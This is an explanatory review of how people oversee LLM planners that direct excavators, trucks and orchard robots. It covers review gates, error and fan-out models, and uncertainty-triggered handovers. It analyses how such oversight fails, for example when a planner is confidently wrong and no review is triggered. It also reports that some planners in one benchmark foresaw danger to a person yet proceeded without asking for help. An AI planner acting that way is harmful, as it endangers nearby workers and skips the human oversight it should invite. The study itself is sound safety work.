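# Human-on-the-loop oversight of AI planners in construction and agricultural robotics: where human checks belong and what they catch

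## How AI planners direct machines, and the two kinds of human control

AI planners are programs that turn an instruction in ordinary language into an ordered set of tasks for machines. On construction sites, those machines are excavators, dump trucks and cranes; on farms, they include wheeled robots that carry cameras and sensors between rows of trees. The planner is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It writes a plan, other software turns the plan into motion, and a person may check the work along the way. In human-in-the-loop control, the machines cannot start until that person approves. In human-on-the-loop control, the machines go ahead by themselves while the person watches and can step in.

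Before LLMs, engineers wrote such plans by hand, which is manageable for one machine. But an excavator that works with trucks needs rules about which machine waits for which. Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* that writing those rules takes more time as jobs grow in size and variety, so they had an LLM do the writing.

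### From an instruction to a moving machine

Suppose a foreman types "load soil onto the truck and take it to the tip", the tip being the place where trucks empty their loads. In a system like the one Tsutsumi and colleagues built, the LLM receives this sentence together with a list of what each machine can do. The excavator can move, return to a resting pose, dig and release, level soil and gather it; the truck can move and dump. The LLM also receives a list of signals that the site's sensors keep up to date, and rules for inventing more signals. From all this it writes an action sequence, a list that a person can read:

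1. Excavator: return to resting pose.
2. Truck: drive to the loading point. Wait until the excavator is at rest.
3. Excavator: dig, and release the soil into the truck. Wait until the truck is at the loading point.
4. Excavator: return to resting pose. Wait until there is soil in the truck.
5. Truck: drive to the tip. Wait until there is soil in the truck and the excavator is at rest.
6. Truck: dump the soil. Wait until the truck is at the tip.

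Tsutsumi and colleagues write line *i* as A_i = (S_i(M_i, p_i), C_i, R_i), where S_i is the skill, M_i is the machine, p_i gives details such as a destination, and C_i is the condition that must be met first. R_i is an optional comment in which the LLM writes its reason for the step, which a reviewer can read alongside the commands.

The conditions consist of synchronisation flags, shared true-or-false signals that make one machine wait for another. Sensors set some flags, such as the one for soil in the truck. The LLM creates others, such as "excavator at rest", and must specify when each turns true and false. Every machine reads the flags from one common store. A condition can join several flags with "and" or "or", as line 5 does.

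Other planners represent the same information as a task graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second starts. The graph for the foreman's job is nearly a straight line. A second truck would add a branch, because it could drive up while the first truck is on its way to the tip.

A second LLM step converts the action sequence into behaviour trees, one per machine, because a list or diagram cannot run a machine. A behaviour tree is a branching program that software runs repeatedly. On each pass, called a "tick", it determines which action the machine should start, continue or abandon. Tsutsumi and colleagues give the LLM a template that places a condition check to the left of each action. The truck's tree checks the flag "excavator at rest" at every tick and starts the drive only when the flag is true. The check continues during the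 drive because every tick starts again from the leftmost branch. If the excavator swings out while the truck is approaching, the flag turns false and the tree interrupts the truck.

This safeguard covers only what the flags describe. If a worker steps behind the truck, nothing in the tree changes unless a sensor sets a flag for people. Waiting can also cause deadlock, where the excavator and the truck wait for each other and neither moves again. In their simulations, Tsutsumi and colleagues counted a plan as successful only if it carried out the instruction without collision, deadlock or a breach of the waiting rules.

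Dispatch sends the approved plan to the machine. Standard robotics software then carries it out in small steps, such as turning a joint to a given angle or following a path. Tsutsumi and colleagues ran almost the same job as the foreman's in an experimental field, using a real excavator and dump truck, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the planner. The truck stood still until the excavator had reached its resting pose, then drove up and took on one load of soil. It waited for the excavator to return to rest before leaving to dump the load.

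A farm robot gets its orders in much the same way. *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2025) describes a system for a single wheeled robot in a pistachio orchard. A user might ask it to measure carbon dioxide at a tree in the middle of the orchard and, if the reading is low, to photograph some trees nearby. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes a mission file from this request, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map with the GPS position of each tree. Software on the robot then converts the file into a behaviour tree. The robot doesn't have to wait for other machines, but the mission is difficult to plan because its next step depends on a reading that nobody can know before the robot arrives.

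After the LLM writes the file and before the robot executes it, the file goes through a stage called "approval", a term Zuzuárregui and Carpin took from an engineering standard for describing robot tasks. No person takes part in it. A program checks that the file follows the required format and returns any error to the LLM, which tries again. A second check on the robot confirms that the file arrived intact. The robot then carries out whatever mission the file contains, although an onboard module can end the trip early if the battery might not last.

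### Incomplete plans and unsafe plans

An incomplete plan lacks a step, a condition or a dependency that the job needs. In the orchard work, one request told the robot to "take 2 pictures of nearby trees" after a low reading. The researchers meant one picture of each of two trees, but GPT-4o planned to visit one tree and photograph it twice, and it kept doing so until they specified that the trees had to be different. The request was ambiguous, so the model was arguably not wrong, but a farmer who wanted pictures of two trees would still get pictures of only one. The automatic approval stage could not have caught this because the file was well formed.

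An unsafe plan would endanger people, machines or property if the machines carried it out. If line 5 of the foreman's plan lacked the condition "the excavator is at rest", the truck would pull away when the sensor registered soil in it, even with the bucket still above it. In the field run, the excavator returned to its resting pose after loading to clear the truck's way out. Without that condition, the plan is both incomplete and unsafe. The two faults often occur together, but a plan can have only one. If line 5 instead lacked the condition that soil is in the truck, the truck may drive off empty as soon as it arrives, which wastes a trip. A plan can also contain every necessary step and still send a loaded truck across a path where people walk.

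Either fault can have serious consequences on construction sites and farms, because the machines are heavy, people work on foot around them, and digging changes the ground that the plan describes. Older planning methods need a full symbolic model of the world, and Tsutsumi and colleagues list shifting terrain and incomplete sensing among the reasons these methods work poorly for earthworks. Zuzuárregui and Carpin assume that the robot has no network connection during its mission, so an LLM in a distant data centre cannot revise a failing plan, and a supervisor in an office may not find out until the robot is back. The users are also not specialists, so a farmer who knows which trees the robot should visit may be unable to read the plan file and notice that one is missing.

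### Where the loop came from

The "loop" originally meant the feedback loop of a control system, in which sensors report to a controller, the controller commands motors, and the sensors register the result. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. In the following decade, engineers developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process continuously while a person watches, gives it new instructions from time to time, and intervenes when necessary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, is the source of a well-known ten-level scale of automation, which ranges from the person doing everything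 to the computer acting without regard to the person.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a polemic against the imprecise use of "loop" terms, cites a 1991 aviation principle called "management by consent", under which automation needs the pilot's agreement before it begins a new phase of flight. Under its counterpart, management by exception, the automation carries on unless the pilot objects. These two terms describe in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, respectively, somewhat better than the loop metaphor does.

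Debate over autonomous weapons then established the three terms used today. DiNapoli cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions. A human-in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a human command, a human-on-the-loop weapon acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human-on-the-loop control appealed partly because of its speed. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told US senators that the military had to move from "in" to "on" the loop so that machines could make the decisions suited to them fast enough. Machine learning added another meaning. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), "human in the loop" now combines the aviation operator who prevents harm, the officer who authorises an attack, and the person whose corrections train a model.

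### What happens if the person does nothing

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the most usable definitions, because it defines human control by the person's causal role rather than their position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The remaining case is out-of-the-loop control, where the process produces its output by default and nobody can intervene.

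In practice, a person is in the loop if the machine stays put when they do nothing, and at most on the loop if it moves anyway.

Whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on which process is meant. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. A driver who monitors it is on the loop for speed control, but in the loop if the process includes steering and deciding to switch the system on. *Principles into Practice* makes the same point about an air-to-air missile, where the pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance. The choice of process matters especially for AI planners, because someone always has to type the instruction. If that counted, every system that takes plain-language instructions would have a human in the loop, and the term would not distinguish one such system from another. It therefore makes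 sense to define the process as starting just after the instruction.

DiNapoli, like Wilson and colleagues, would rather drop the term "loop". DiNapoli objects, among other things, that the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. That is true, and Baum and Laux accept it. On their account, someone who clicks "approve" on everything without thought is in the loop but provides no oversight, while a prepared and attentive person on the loop may provide a good deal. The labels describe a person's position in a chain of causes and don't guarantee safety. Wilson and colleagues object that most AI systems that make decisions contain no loop, because information goes in, a decision comes out, and nothing feeds back. They exempt robots, whose sensors and motors do form a loop. A site with an AI planner has both kinds of system, since the excavator's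 motion runs in a true control loop but the writing of its plan is a decision without one.

### Three awkward cases

A review screen that shows the foreman each plan and approves it automatically after sixty seconds puts the foreman on the loop, even if a vendor might sell it as a gate, because the truck moves even when the foreman is away. Baum and Laux place the boundary between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control between the fifth and sixth levels of a later version of the ten-level scale. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. On the scale, this is one more step up in automation, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind. They are right, because an absent reviewer only delays the work at level five but lets an unread plan through at level six. A timer that *rejects* the plan when it runs out would leave the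 foreman in the loop.

The next case is a supervisor who has a stop button but cannot see the plan. In *Warfare*, Reitinger classes a sentry gun as out-of-the-loop even though its commander can switch it off, because once active it selects and engages targets by itself. Under Baum and Laux's definition, the gun is not out-of-the-loop, since switching it off prevents what it would otherwise do. Their definition seems better for an excavator, but only when applied to its motion. The supervisor can halt a truck that is heading for a ditch, but cannot detect a missing step, because nothing in the truck's movement shows that the plan should have sent it somewhere else first. Wilson and colleagues point out that human-factors researchers have long used "out of the loop" to mean a loss of awareness caused by a break in the flow of information to the operator. That sense fits this supervisor, who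 has some control but lacks the information to use it well.

A shortage of labour makes it attractive to have one person approve plans for ten machines. Because each machine waits for approval, this still counts as human-in-the-loop control, but the person has much more to do. If a careful reading takes three minutes and each machine needs a new plan every twenty minutes, ten machines require thirty minutes of reading in every twenty. Either machines stand idle in a queue, or the person spends at most two minutes on each plan and has no time left to watch the machines. Approval is then likely to become Baum and Laux's rubber stamp, even though neither the software nor the label has changed.

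### Both kinds of control on one site

Most real arrangements mix the two. The foreman's system could hold the action sequence until the foreman approves it, which puts the foreman in the loop for planning. After dispatch, the trees run by default while the same foreman watches, ready to stop them, which puts the foreman on the loop for execution. Baum and Laux give the similar example of a self-driving car that asks before changing lanes, picks its route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. They see a danger in giving both jobs to one person, because someone who has just approved a plan is part of the process that produced it and may lack the distance to notice that it is going wrong. If a site cannot spare a second person for live supervision, they suggest that someone independent should at least review the overall pattern of decisions.

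Such a review is a form of on-the-loop control that Baum and Laux call asynchronous. A manager who reads yesterday's logs is too late to stop a truck but can change how the system behaves in future. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their scheme and predicts that delayed review will become more common as AI systems act more independently. An engineer who sets a speed limit or a no-go area before the shift, and revises it with experience, exercises what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. This may be the only kind of control available when events happen too fast for a person to intervene.

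Research papers seldom draw these distinctions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) groups in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs as ways to provide real-time oversight. According to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), in many systems labelled human-in-the-loop, a person decides and the AI only advises. The robotics papers use the terms just as loosely. Tsutsumi and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for an optional step in which a user may read the action sequence or the behaviour trees and type corrections for the LLM to incorporate. Their system can also produce plans without that step, and they ran one model both ways in simulation. Because the system can work without the reviewer, the reviewer is on the loop, whatever the paper's diagram calls the role. In the orchard system, the stage between plan and robot is called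 "approval", but a farmer could type a request and walk away, and the robot would still set off.

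## The argument for reviewing plans between stages

A planner that works in stages produces output that a person can read before any machine moves. In Tsutsumi and colleagues' system, this output is first the action sequence and then the behaviour trees. A review gate is a point between two stages where the plan waits until someone or something approves it. The case for putting gates there, instead of reading only the finished plan, has four premises: each stage adds its own errors, an early error is easier to see before the next stage expands it into code, correcting a plan takes little effort while the machines stand still, and some of what machines do on a site is permanent.

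All four are plausible, but each has a weak point, and together they leave out the supervisor's attention, which every gate uses up.

### The premises and their weak points

Errors can enter at every stage because every stage involves interpretation. The LLM can pick the wrong tip when it writes the foreman's action sequence, or drop a waiting condition when it converts a correct sequence into behaviour trees. Early errors also spread to later steps. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when software agents should decline to act, describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step and builds the later steps on it.

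Some stages may be more error-prone than others, though. If the tree-writing stage mostly fills in a template, it may add few errors, yet a gate after it takes as much of the supervisor's time as a gate after a stage that adds many. A failed step also doesn't always ruin the task, because an agent may retry the command or plan again, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The argument therefore supports gates after the stages that go wrong most, but not necessarily after every stage.

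Comparing the two products seems to support the claim that early errors are easier to see. The foreman's action sequence has six lines in near-ordinary English. The trees are in XML, a markup format for software, and for jobs with several machines they averaged 76 to 99 nodes with the two best models. A foreman who would notice in line 5 that the truck leaves too soon might never find the same fault in the XML. But the reader has to think of any missing condition unaided, and the LLM's comments justifying each step may make the list look more complete than it is. Other faults arise only after the list is written. For example, "Drive to the tip" doesn't specify a route. The second stage takes a stored path from the system's database, and that path may cross a footpath, so an early check can't replace a late one.

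Before dispatch, a supervisor can correct a plan by typing a sentence and running the planner again. For coordinated jobs, Claude Opus 4.6 took about 50 seconds to generate a plan and GPT-5.2 about 143. After dispatch, the same correction can mean halting several machines, finding out what each has already done, and planning again from a half-finished job. However, the LLM responds to the user's comment by regenerating the whole action sequence instead of editing the faulty line, so a fix to line 5 could change line 2. A supervisor who checks only line 5 then approves a list they haven't read in full. The new plan may also fail to fix the fault. Review delays sound plans as well as faulty ones, and idle machines cost money.

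Some actions can't be undone. An excavator can refill a hole but can't mend a cable it has cut, and a sprayer can't recover herbicide from a crop. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper about digital tasks that resist automation, borrows an idea from investment theory that also applies to digging. If a decision is irreversible, its result uncertain and its timing open, acting now gives up the value of waiting to learn more, so the threshold for acting should be higher than the expected result alone would suggest. However, it is often unclear from a plan which step is irreversible. "Dig at point B" is routine unless a cable runs under point B, and the reviewer will know about the cable only if it is on the map. A check just before the permanent step may also come late. According to Lin and colleagues, handing a decision to a person is most valuable before the agent commits, and may be less valuable as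 side effects accumulate.

### An illustrative error model

Suppose, for illustration, that a planner has three stages and each independently has a 10% chance of adding an error. With no review, 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of plans would reach the machines with at least one error.

If a single review at the end catches each error half the time, each stage still has a 5% chance of leaving an error in the plan, and 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of plans are faulty. A supervisor who reviews each stage's output as it appears has less to read at once and can follow it more easily. If the supervisor therefore catches 80% of each stage's errors, the chance of a surviving error drops to 2% per stage, and 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of plans are faulty.

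All of this improvement comes from the higher detection rate. The supervisor reads each error once in both arrangements, so the number of gates makes no difference by itself. If the extra reviews tire the supervisor until detection falls to 50%, the share of faulty plans goes back to 14.3%, and three reviews achieve no more than one. In this model, gates help only if the supervisor detects a larger share of errors than in one reading of the finished plan, and only measurements of human detection can settle whether that happens.

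Fatigue is a realistic worry. Mou and Wynn (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most methods for deciding when software should hand a decision to an expert treat the expert's reliability as constant, although it varies with tiredness and bias. Their method tracks the expert's recent results and adjusts how often it hands over decisions. It did better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. It would be harder to use on a building site because it needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, and a supervisor who passes a faulty plan may not learn of the fault for hours, if at all.

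The model also counts every noticed error as repaired. If only 80% of noticed errors are repaired, the three gates leave 10.4% of plans faulty, compared with 16.9% for the single review. More gates also mean more false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound work at each reading, one gate holds up 5% of sound plans and three hold up 14.3%.

### When misses are correlated

In practice a later gate gives the supervisor another chance at an earlier error. If the action sequence names the wrong tip, the wrong tip is still there in the trees. When each new reading is an independent chance to catch the error, an error from the first stage has to slip past three readings, one from the second stage past two, and one from the third past one. At 80% detection, the share of faulty plans becomes

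1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.2³)(1 − 0.1 × 0.2²)(1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 2.5%.

But the same person's misses are unlikely to be independent. A supervisor who doesn't know that the truck must wait for the bucket won't know it on the third reading either. If misses are perfectly correlated, anyone who overlooks an error on the first reading will overlook it on every later one.

| Arrangement | Detection at each reading | Faulty plans if misses are independent | Faulty plans if misses repeat |
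|---|---|---|---|
| One final review | 50% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Review after each stage | 80% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Review after each stage, tired supervisor | 50% | 8.5% | 14.3% |

Given reviewer fatigue, extra gates are therefore useful only to the extent that a later review catches what an earlier one missed. A second person with different knowledge or an automatic checker makes this more likely. Having the same foreman look again probably adds little.

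Correlation between misses of *different* errors has an effect that runs the other way. Imagine a supervisor who catches everything on four days out of five and nothing on the fifth. The average detection rate is still 80%, but with one reading per error the share of faulty plans falls slightly, to 0.2 × 27.1% = 5.4%, because the surviving errors pile up in the same plans. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

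P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. When ρ is positive, both steps succeed together more often than simple multiplication predicts. Lin and colleagues found positive correlation of this kind when AI agents worked through ALFWorld, a simulated household. For a site manager it is thin comfort. The average looks a little better, but on the fifth day every fault in every plan gets through, on all the machines at once.

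### How many machines one person can serve

Each gate also uses up time, which limits the number of machines per supervisor:

machines ≤ 60 / (plans per hour × gates × minutes per review).

If each machine needs two plans an hour and each review takes two minutes, one supervisor can oversee 60 / (2 × 3 × 2) = 5 machines with three gates, or 15 with one.

Robotics researchers have a name for this quantity. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time, which is how long a robot stays acceptably effective after its user stops attending to it, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time the user spends on it:

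fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort.

At two plans an hour, each machine has a 30-minute cycle. With three gates, the supervisor spends six minutes of each cycle on a machine and can leave it unattended for the other 24, so fan-out, the number of machines one supervisor can handle, is 30/6 = 5. With one gate, review takes two minutes and fan-out is 30/2 = 15. The capacity limit is thus the fan-out when plan review is the supervisor's only interaction with the machines.

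Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a slightly different ratio, activity time divided by interaction time, which shows the effect of machines standing idle during review. If a machine stands still during its six minutes of review, it works for only 24 minutes of each 30-minute cycle, and 24/6 = 4. The supervisor has five machines but keeps an average of four working. All five could work if the supervisor reviewed each machine's next plan while it carried out the current one. But this would lengthen the gap between approval and execution, during which the ground may change.

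Both ratios are optimistic. Olsen and Wood break interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps probably take longer as the fleet grows. Users also tend to step in before they have to. Olsen and Wood estimated neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck, but real users stepped in far sooner, partly because they didn't trust the robots to work out small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its user thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

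Waiting further reduces the number of machines one operator can supervise. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added delays to a drone simulation to account for queues, operators reorienting themselves, and operators losing track of what was happening. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness, and by 36% under management by exception, a form of on-the-loop control. If the same proportions held on a construction site, the 15 machines would become about five in the worst case and about ten with management by exception. Simulated drones are a loose guide to trucks, but ignoring delays should overestimate capacity in both cases.

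Two minutes per review is a guess. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study that used fan-out to choose the size of its drone fleets, pilots took about 51 seconds on average to replan routes. A plan for an excavator and two trucks may well take longer to read. On a farm, the supervisor may also have to walk to the robot. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) simulates a single supervisor who leaves the control centre to reach failed robots, and choosing which robot to visit first becomes a separate planning problem.

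Supervision by intervention takes less time on average, because the work grows with the number of failures instead of the number of plans. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured the time a person spent rescuing one robot arm as it practised tasks, and extrapolated to ten. In the most demanding task, 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation implied that ten arms would occupy one person 31% of the time. Under the assumptions above, ten site machines with one gate each would take 67% of the supervisor's time, and three gates each would need twice the time available. But according to the paper, these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once. A supervisor who is busy 31% of the time can still face three stuck machines together, and if they are heavy vehicles, the third can't always wait.

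It may be sensible to stay well below the limit anyway. In a simulation of several operators sharing a fleet, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Extra machines also don't always help. For example, fifteen trucks served by one excavator spend most of their time waiting in line.

### What automation does to the person who checks it

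These limits concern the supervisor's time, but the work also affects the supervisor's alertness and skills. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator with the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also watch for rare failures, which people are bad at staying alert for, and take over in a crisis with skills that have faded from lack of use. More reliable automation may therefore leave the operator less prepared when it fails. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) traces the same problem in robot teams to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust.

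Bainbridge's argument supports review gates up to a point. A supervisor who has read the action sequence knows what the truck should do next and can more easily notice when it goes wrong. But gates also create a new monitoring job. In the illustrative model, the planner already gets each stage right nine times in ten. If that improves to 99 in 100, supervisors will rarely find a fault and will learn not to expect one. Their detection rate could then fall from 80% towards 50%, even if they aren't tired. The site might still be safer overall because there would be fewer faults to catch, but the gates would contribute less and less to that safety.

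A framework that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 helps identify which part of the work a gate changes. It divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A site might let sensors and software do all the gathering and analysis, leave the choice of action to the foreman, and let the machines carry it out. Designers should judge each level first by its effects on the person, such as workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. On that reasoning, a single level for the whole system would be too crude, because choosing where to dig should be less automated than choosing where to turn if a digging mistake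 would do more harm, even when the same planner makes both choices.

### Three rules for placing the gates

A site can review every stage, review only before irreversible steps, or review when the planner reports uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe a general rule from research on handing decisions to experts, which is that software should hand over a decision when its expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. A high chance of error doesn't justify a handover by itself, because the person might do no better or the mistake might be trivial.

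**Reviewing every stage** treats trivial and serious errors alike. If a minute of the supervisor's time counts the same as a minute of delay on site, the earlier figures (a 10% error rate, 80% detection and a two-minute review) put the break-even point at a loss of 25 minutes per error. If the error would send a truck to the wrong tip and waste ten minutes, the review saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes. If the error would stop the site for an eight-hour day, the review saves an average of 38 minutes. Reviewing everything makes most sense for a small fleet, for a new planner whose weak stages nobody knows yet, or where almost any mistake could injure someone.

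**Reviewing only before irreversible steps** puts the effort where the possible loss is largest. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends this for AI agents that write software, saying that the human checkpoint "must fall on the irreversible step, not on the routine one". One reason is that users in an earlier experiment trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, so approving routine steps may become a habit. Macedo also examined 50 published "loops", reusable specifications that let a coding agent work, check its result and decide when to stop. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, involved money or affected live systems.

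The advice is sound but incomplete, and the evidence for it is modest. The 36% figure comes from one person's reading of one public catalogue, and it measures what designers chose to do, not whether the approvals caught anything. Programmers can also let routine steps run because they can restore most files from an earlier version, whereas a routine step on a site can injure someone. A supervisor called only for the dangerous step won't have followed the plan up to then, which is Bainbridge's problem again, so the gate should at least show how the plan reached that point.

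**Reviewing when the planner reports uncertainty** tries to spend attention only where the planner needs help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built such a trigger, KnowNo, with a statistical method called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. The LLM proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM then assigns a probability to each.
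2. Beforehand, researchers collect N example situations, 400 in this case, and label the right option in each. For every example they compute κ = 1 − f, where f is the probability that the LLM gave to the right option. A large κ means that the LLM gave the right option little weight.
3. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The researchers sort the values of κ and take as a cut-off, q, the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
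4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If new situations resemble the examples, the remaining options include the right one with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even when the LLM's probabilities are poor, because the cut-off adjusts to them.

Suppose a site has a north tip and a south tip, and the calibration gives q = 0.8, so the planner keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. The foreman types "take it to the tip". The LLM gives the north tip 0.55 and the south tip 0.40, so the planner keeps both and asks the foreman which one to use. The next morning the north tip is closed, but nobody has updated the planner. Yesterday's loads all went north, so the LLM gives that tip 0.95. The planner keeps only that option and sends the truck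 there without asking.

KnowNo misses confident errors like this because it measures how the probability is spread across the options, and a wrong option can hold nearly all of it. The guarantee permits such errors. With ε at 15%, the right option may be missing from the remaining set in up to 15% of situations, and whenever that set contains only a single wrong option, no human check takes place. Because the 15% is an average over all situations, a planner could meet it and still fail in most of the rare, dangerous ones. The trigger can also miss omitted steps. If none of the four proposals makes the truck wait for the bucket, KnowNo prompts a human check only when "an option not listed here" gets enough probability to stay in the set.

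In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, Ren and colleagues set a target of 75% success. KnowNo chose correct plans in 76% of trials, against 41% when the robot never asked for help. But it asked in 92% of trials, so this hardly freed the person for other work. Better models should ask less often. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 had to ask in 86% of cases to match the success rate PaLM 2 reached by asking in 67%. *Introspective Planning* (2024) cautions that conformal prediction can become less effective when the underlying model reasons poorly. The guarantee also requires a person who answers correctly and a text description that contains everything relevant, and neither is certain on a muddy site with incomplete sensing.

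Selective questions can work very well when the uncertainty lies in the instruction itself. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot that asked about only some uncertainties completed every task, as did one that asked about all of them. A robot that never asked completed 71% of simple tasks and 40% of complex ones. Typical failures came from vague commands, which a question can clarify.

Other evidence is less encouraging about whether planners will ask for help when they should. In a fruit-cutting task in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), some planners predicted the danger to a person in every episode and still went ahead without asking for help. Lin and colleagues found that AI agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The problem continues after dispatch. In *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a system for mixed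 teams of robots, a robot that meets bad terrain or runs low on battery reports it, an LLM reassigns the work, and a person can step in. This depends on the robot noticing the trouble, and *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) notes that robots that can't recognise their own failures "cannot even ask humans for help".

The last two rules work better together. Lin and colleagues suggest that a coarse restriction on whole classes of irreversible action may limit the worst harm when an agent's confidence estimates are inaccurate. On a site, a supervisor would review every plan to dig near buried services at a fixed gate, however confident the planner was, and would review other plans only when the planner's confidence was low. If a quarter of plans reached the fixed gate and low confidence triggered a review of another quarter, the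 supervisor would read half of them. The capacity formula would then allow 30 machines instead of 15, before any deduction for queues and lost awareness. The other half of the plans would run unread, including any in which the planner was confident but wrong about a step that nobody had listed as irreversible.

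## How often planners fail when nobody checks

The 10% error rate in the illustrative model was a guess. Researchers have measured how often planners fail without human correction, and their results range from no failures to a fault in every plan. The results vary partly because the researchers tested different AI models on different jobs, and partly because they defined failure differently. Some checked only whether a plan did what the user wanted, while others counted any breach of a long list of rules.

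### A robot that knows only its trade

In *Zero-shot adaptable task planning for autonomous construction robots*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot with an arm the name of a trade as its only instruction. The planner had to work out the job, the objects to use and the functions to call from a photograph taken by the robot's camera and the manual for its software. As a painter, the robot faced a plywood panel surrounded by paint, rollers and a ladder. As a safety inspector, it saw a worker who had taken off his hard hat and gloves, and it was supposed to pick them up and warn him. As a floor tiler, it had to continue a half-finished floor.

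The researchers compared four designs, built from one to four "agents", which are language models with separate roles. The single agent looked at the photograph and wrote the robot's code. With two agents, one looked at the photograph and planned, and the other wrote the code. The three-agent design had an observer, a planner and an "actor" that wrote the code. The four-agent design added an "editor", which checked the code against the observer's description and the robot's manual and could send mistakes back to the actor. All four designs used small, free models that run on a laptop. Each design planned each job 20 times, as did GPT-4o for comparison, making 300 plans in total.

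Each plan received a score out of ten for correctness, temporal understanding and executability. Correctness covered the choice of objects and functions and whether the planner had identified the purpose of the scene. Temporal understanding mainly measured the order of the steps. Executability depended on whether the plan used only existing functions, named specific objects in the scene and avoided made-up positions.

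Adding the editor as a fourth agent raised the team's average across the three scores from 5.7, about level with GPT-4o, to 6.5. The four-agent team took 26 seconds per plan, compared with 11 for the single agent. For the safety inspector, the ordering of steps stopped improving after the second agent. In one set of painter plans, the single agent planned to stain the wall instead of the plywood, and the two-agent team planned to paint the floor. The three-agent team planned to prime the right panel but made little use of the tools, while the four-agent team produced a sensible plan.

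Extra agents improved executability much less. GPT-4o scored about 55%, the small models reached roughly 80% of that level, and three agents did no better than one. All four sample painter plans contained invented spatial data. Naderi and colleagues blame the models' weak grasp of three-dimensional space and the noise that extra agents add. A simpler reason may also be that the editor knew no more than the actor about how far away the panel was. The editor could look up a function in the manual, but neither the manual nor a description of a photograph gives that distance.

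The 55% is a rating of written plans, not the share of plans that worked. GPT-4o gave the ratings, including those for its own plans, while two researchers supervised and checked them. If GPT-4o favoured itself, the four-agent team's lead is more impressive than it looks, but the 55% is too high. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the figure is a poor guide to what current planners can do.

### Well-formed missions that go to the wrong place

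The orchard planner that Zuzuárregui and Carpin built at the University of California, Merced, also used GPT-4o. Its mission files are "Level 1" plans under the IEEE 1872.1-2024 standard, meaning they specify what the robot should do but not how a particular robot will do it, which makes it easier to change robots. When a file failed the format check, one retry always fixed it.

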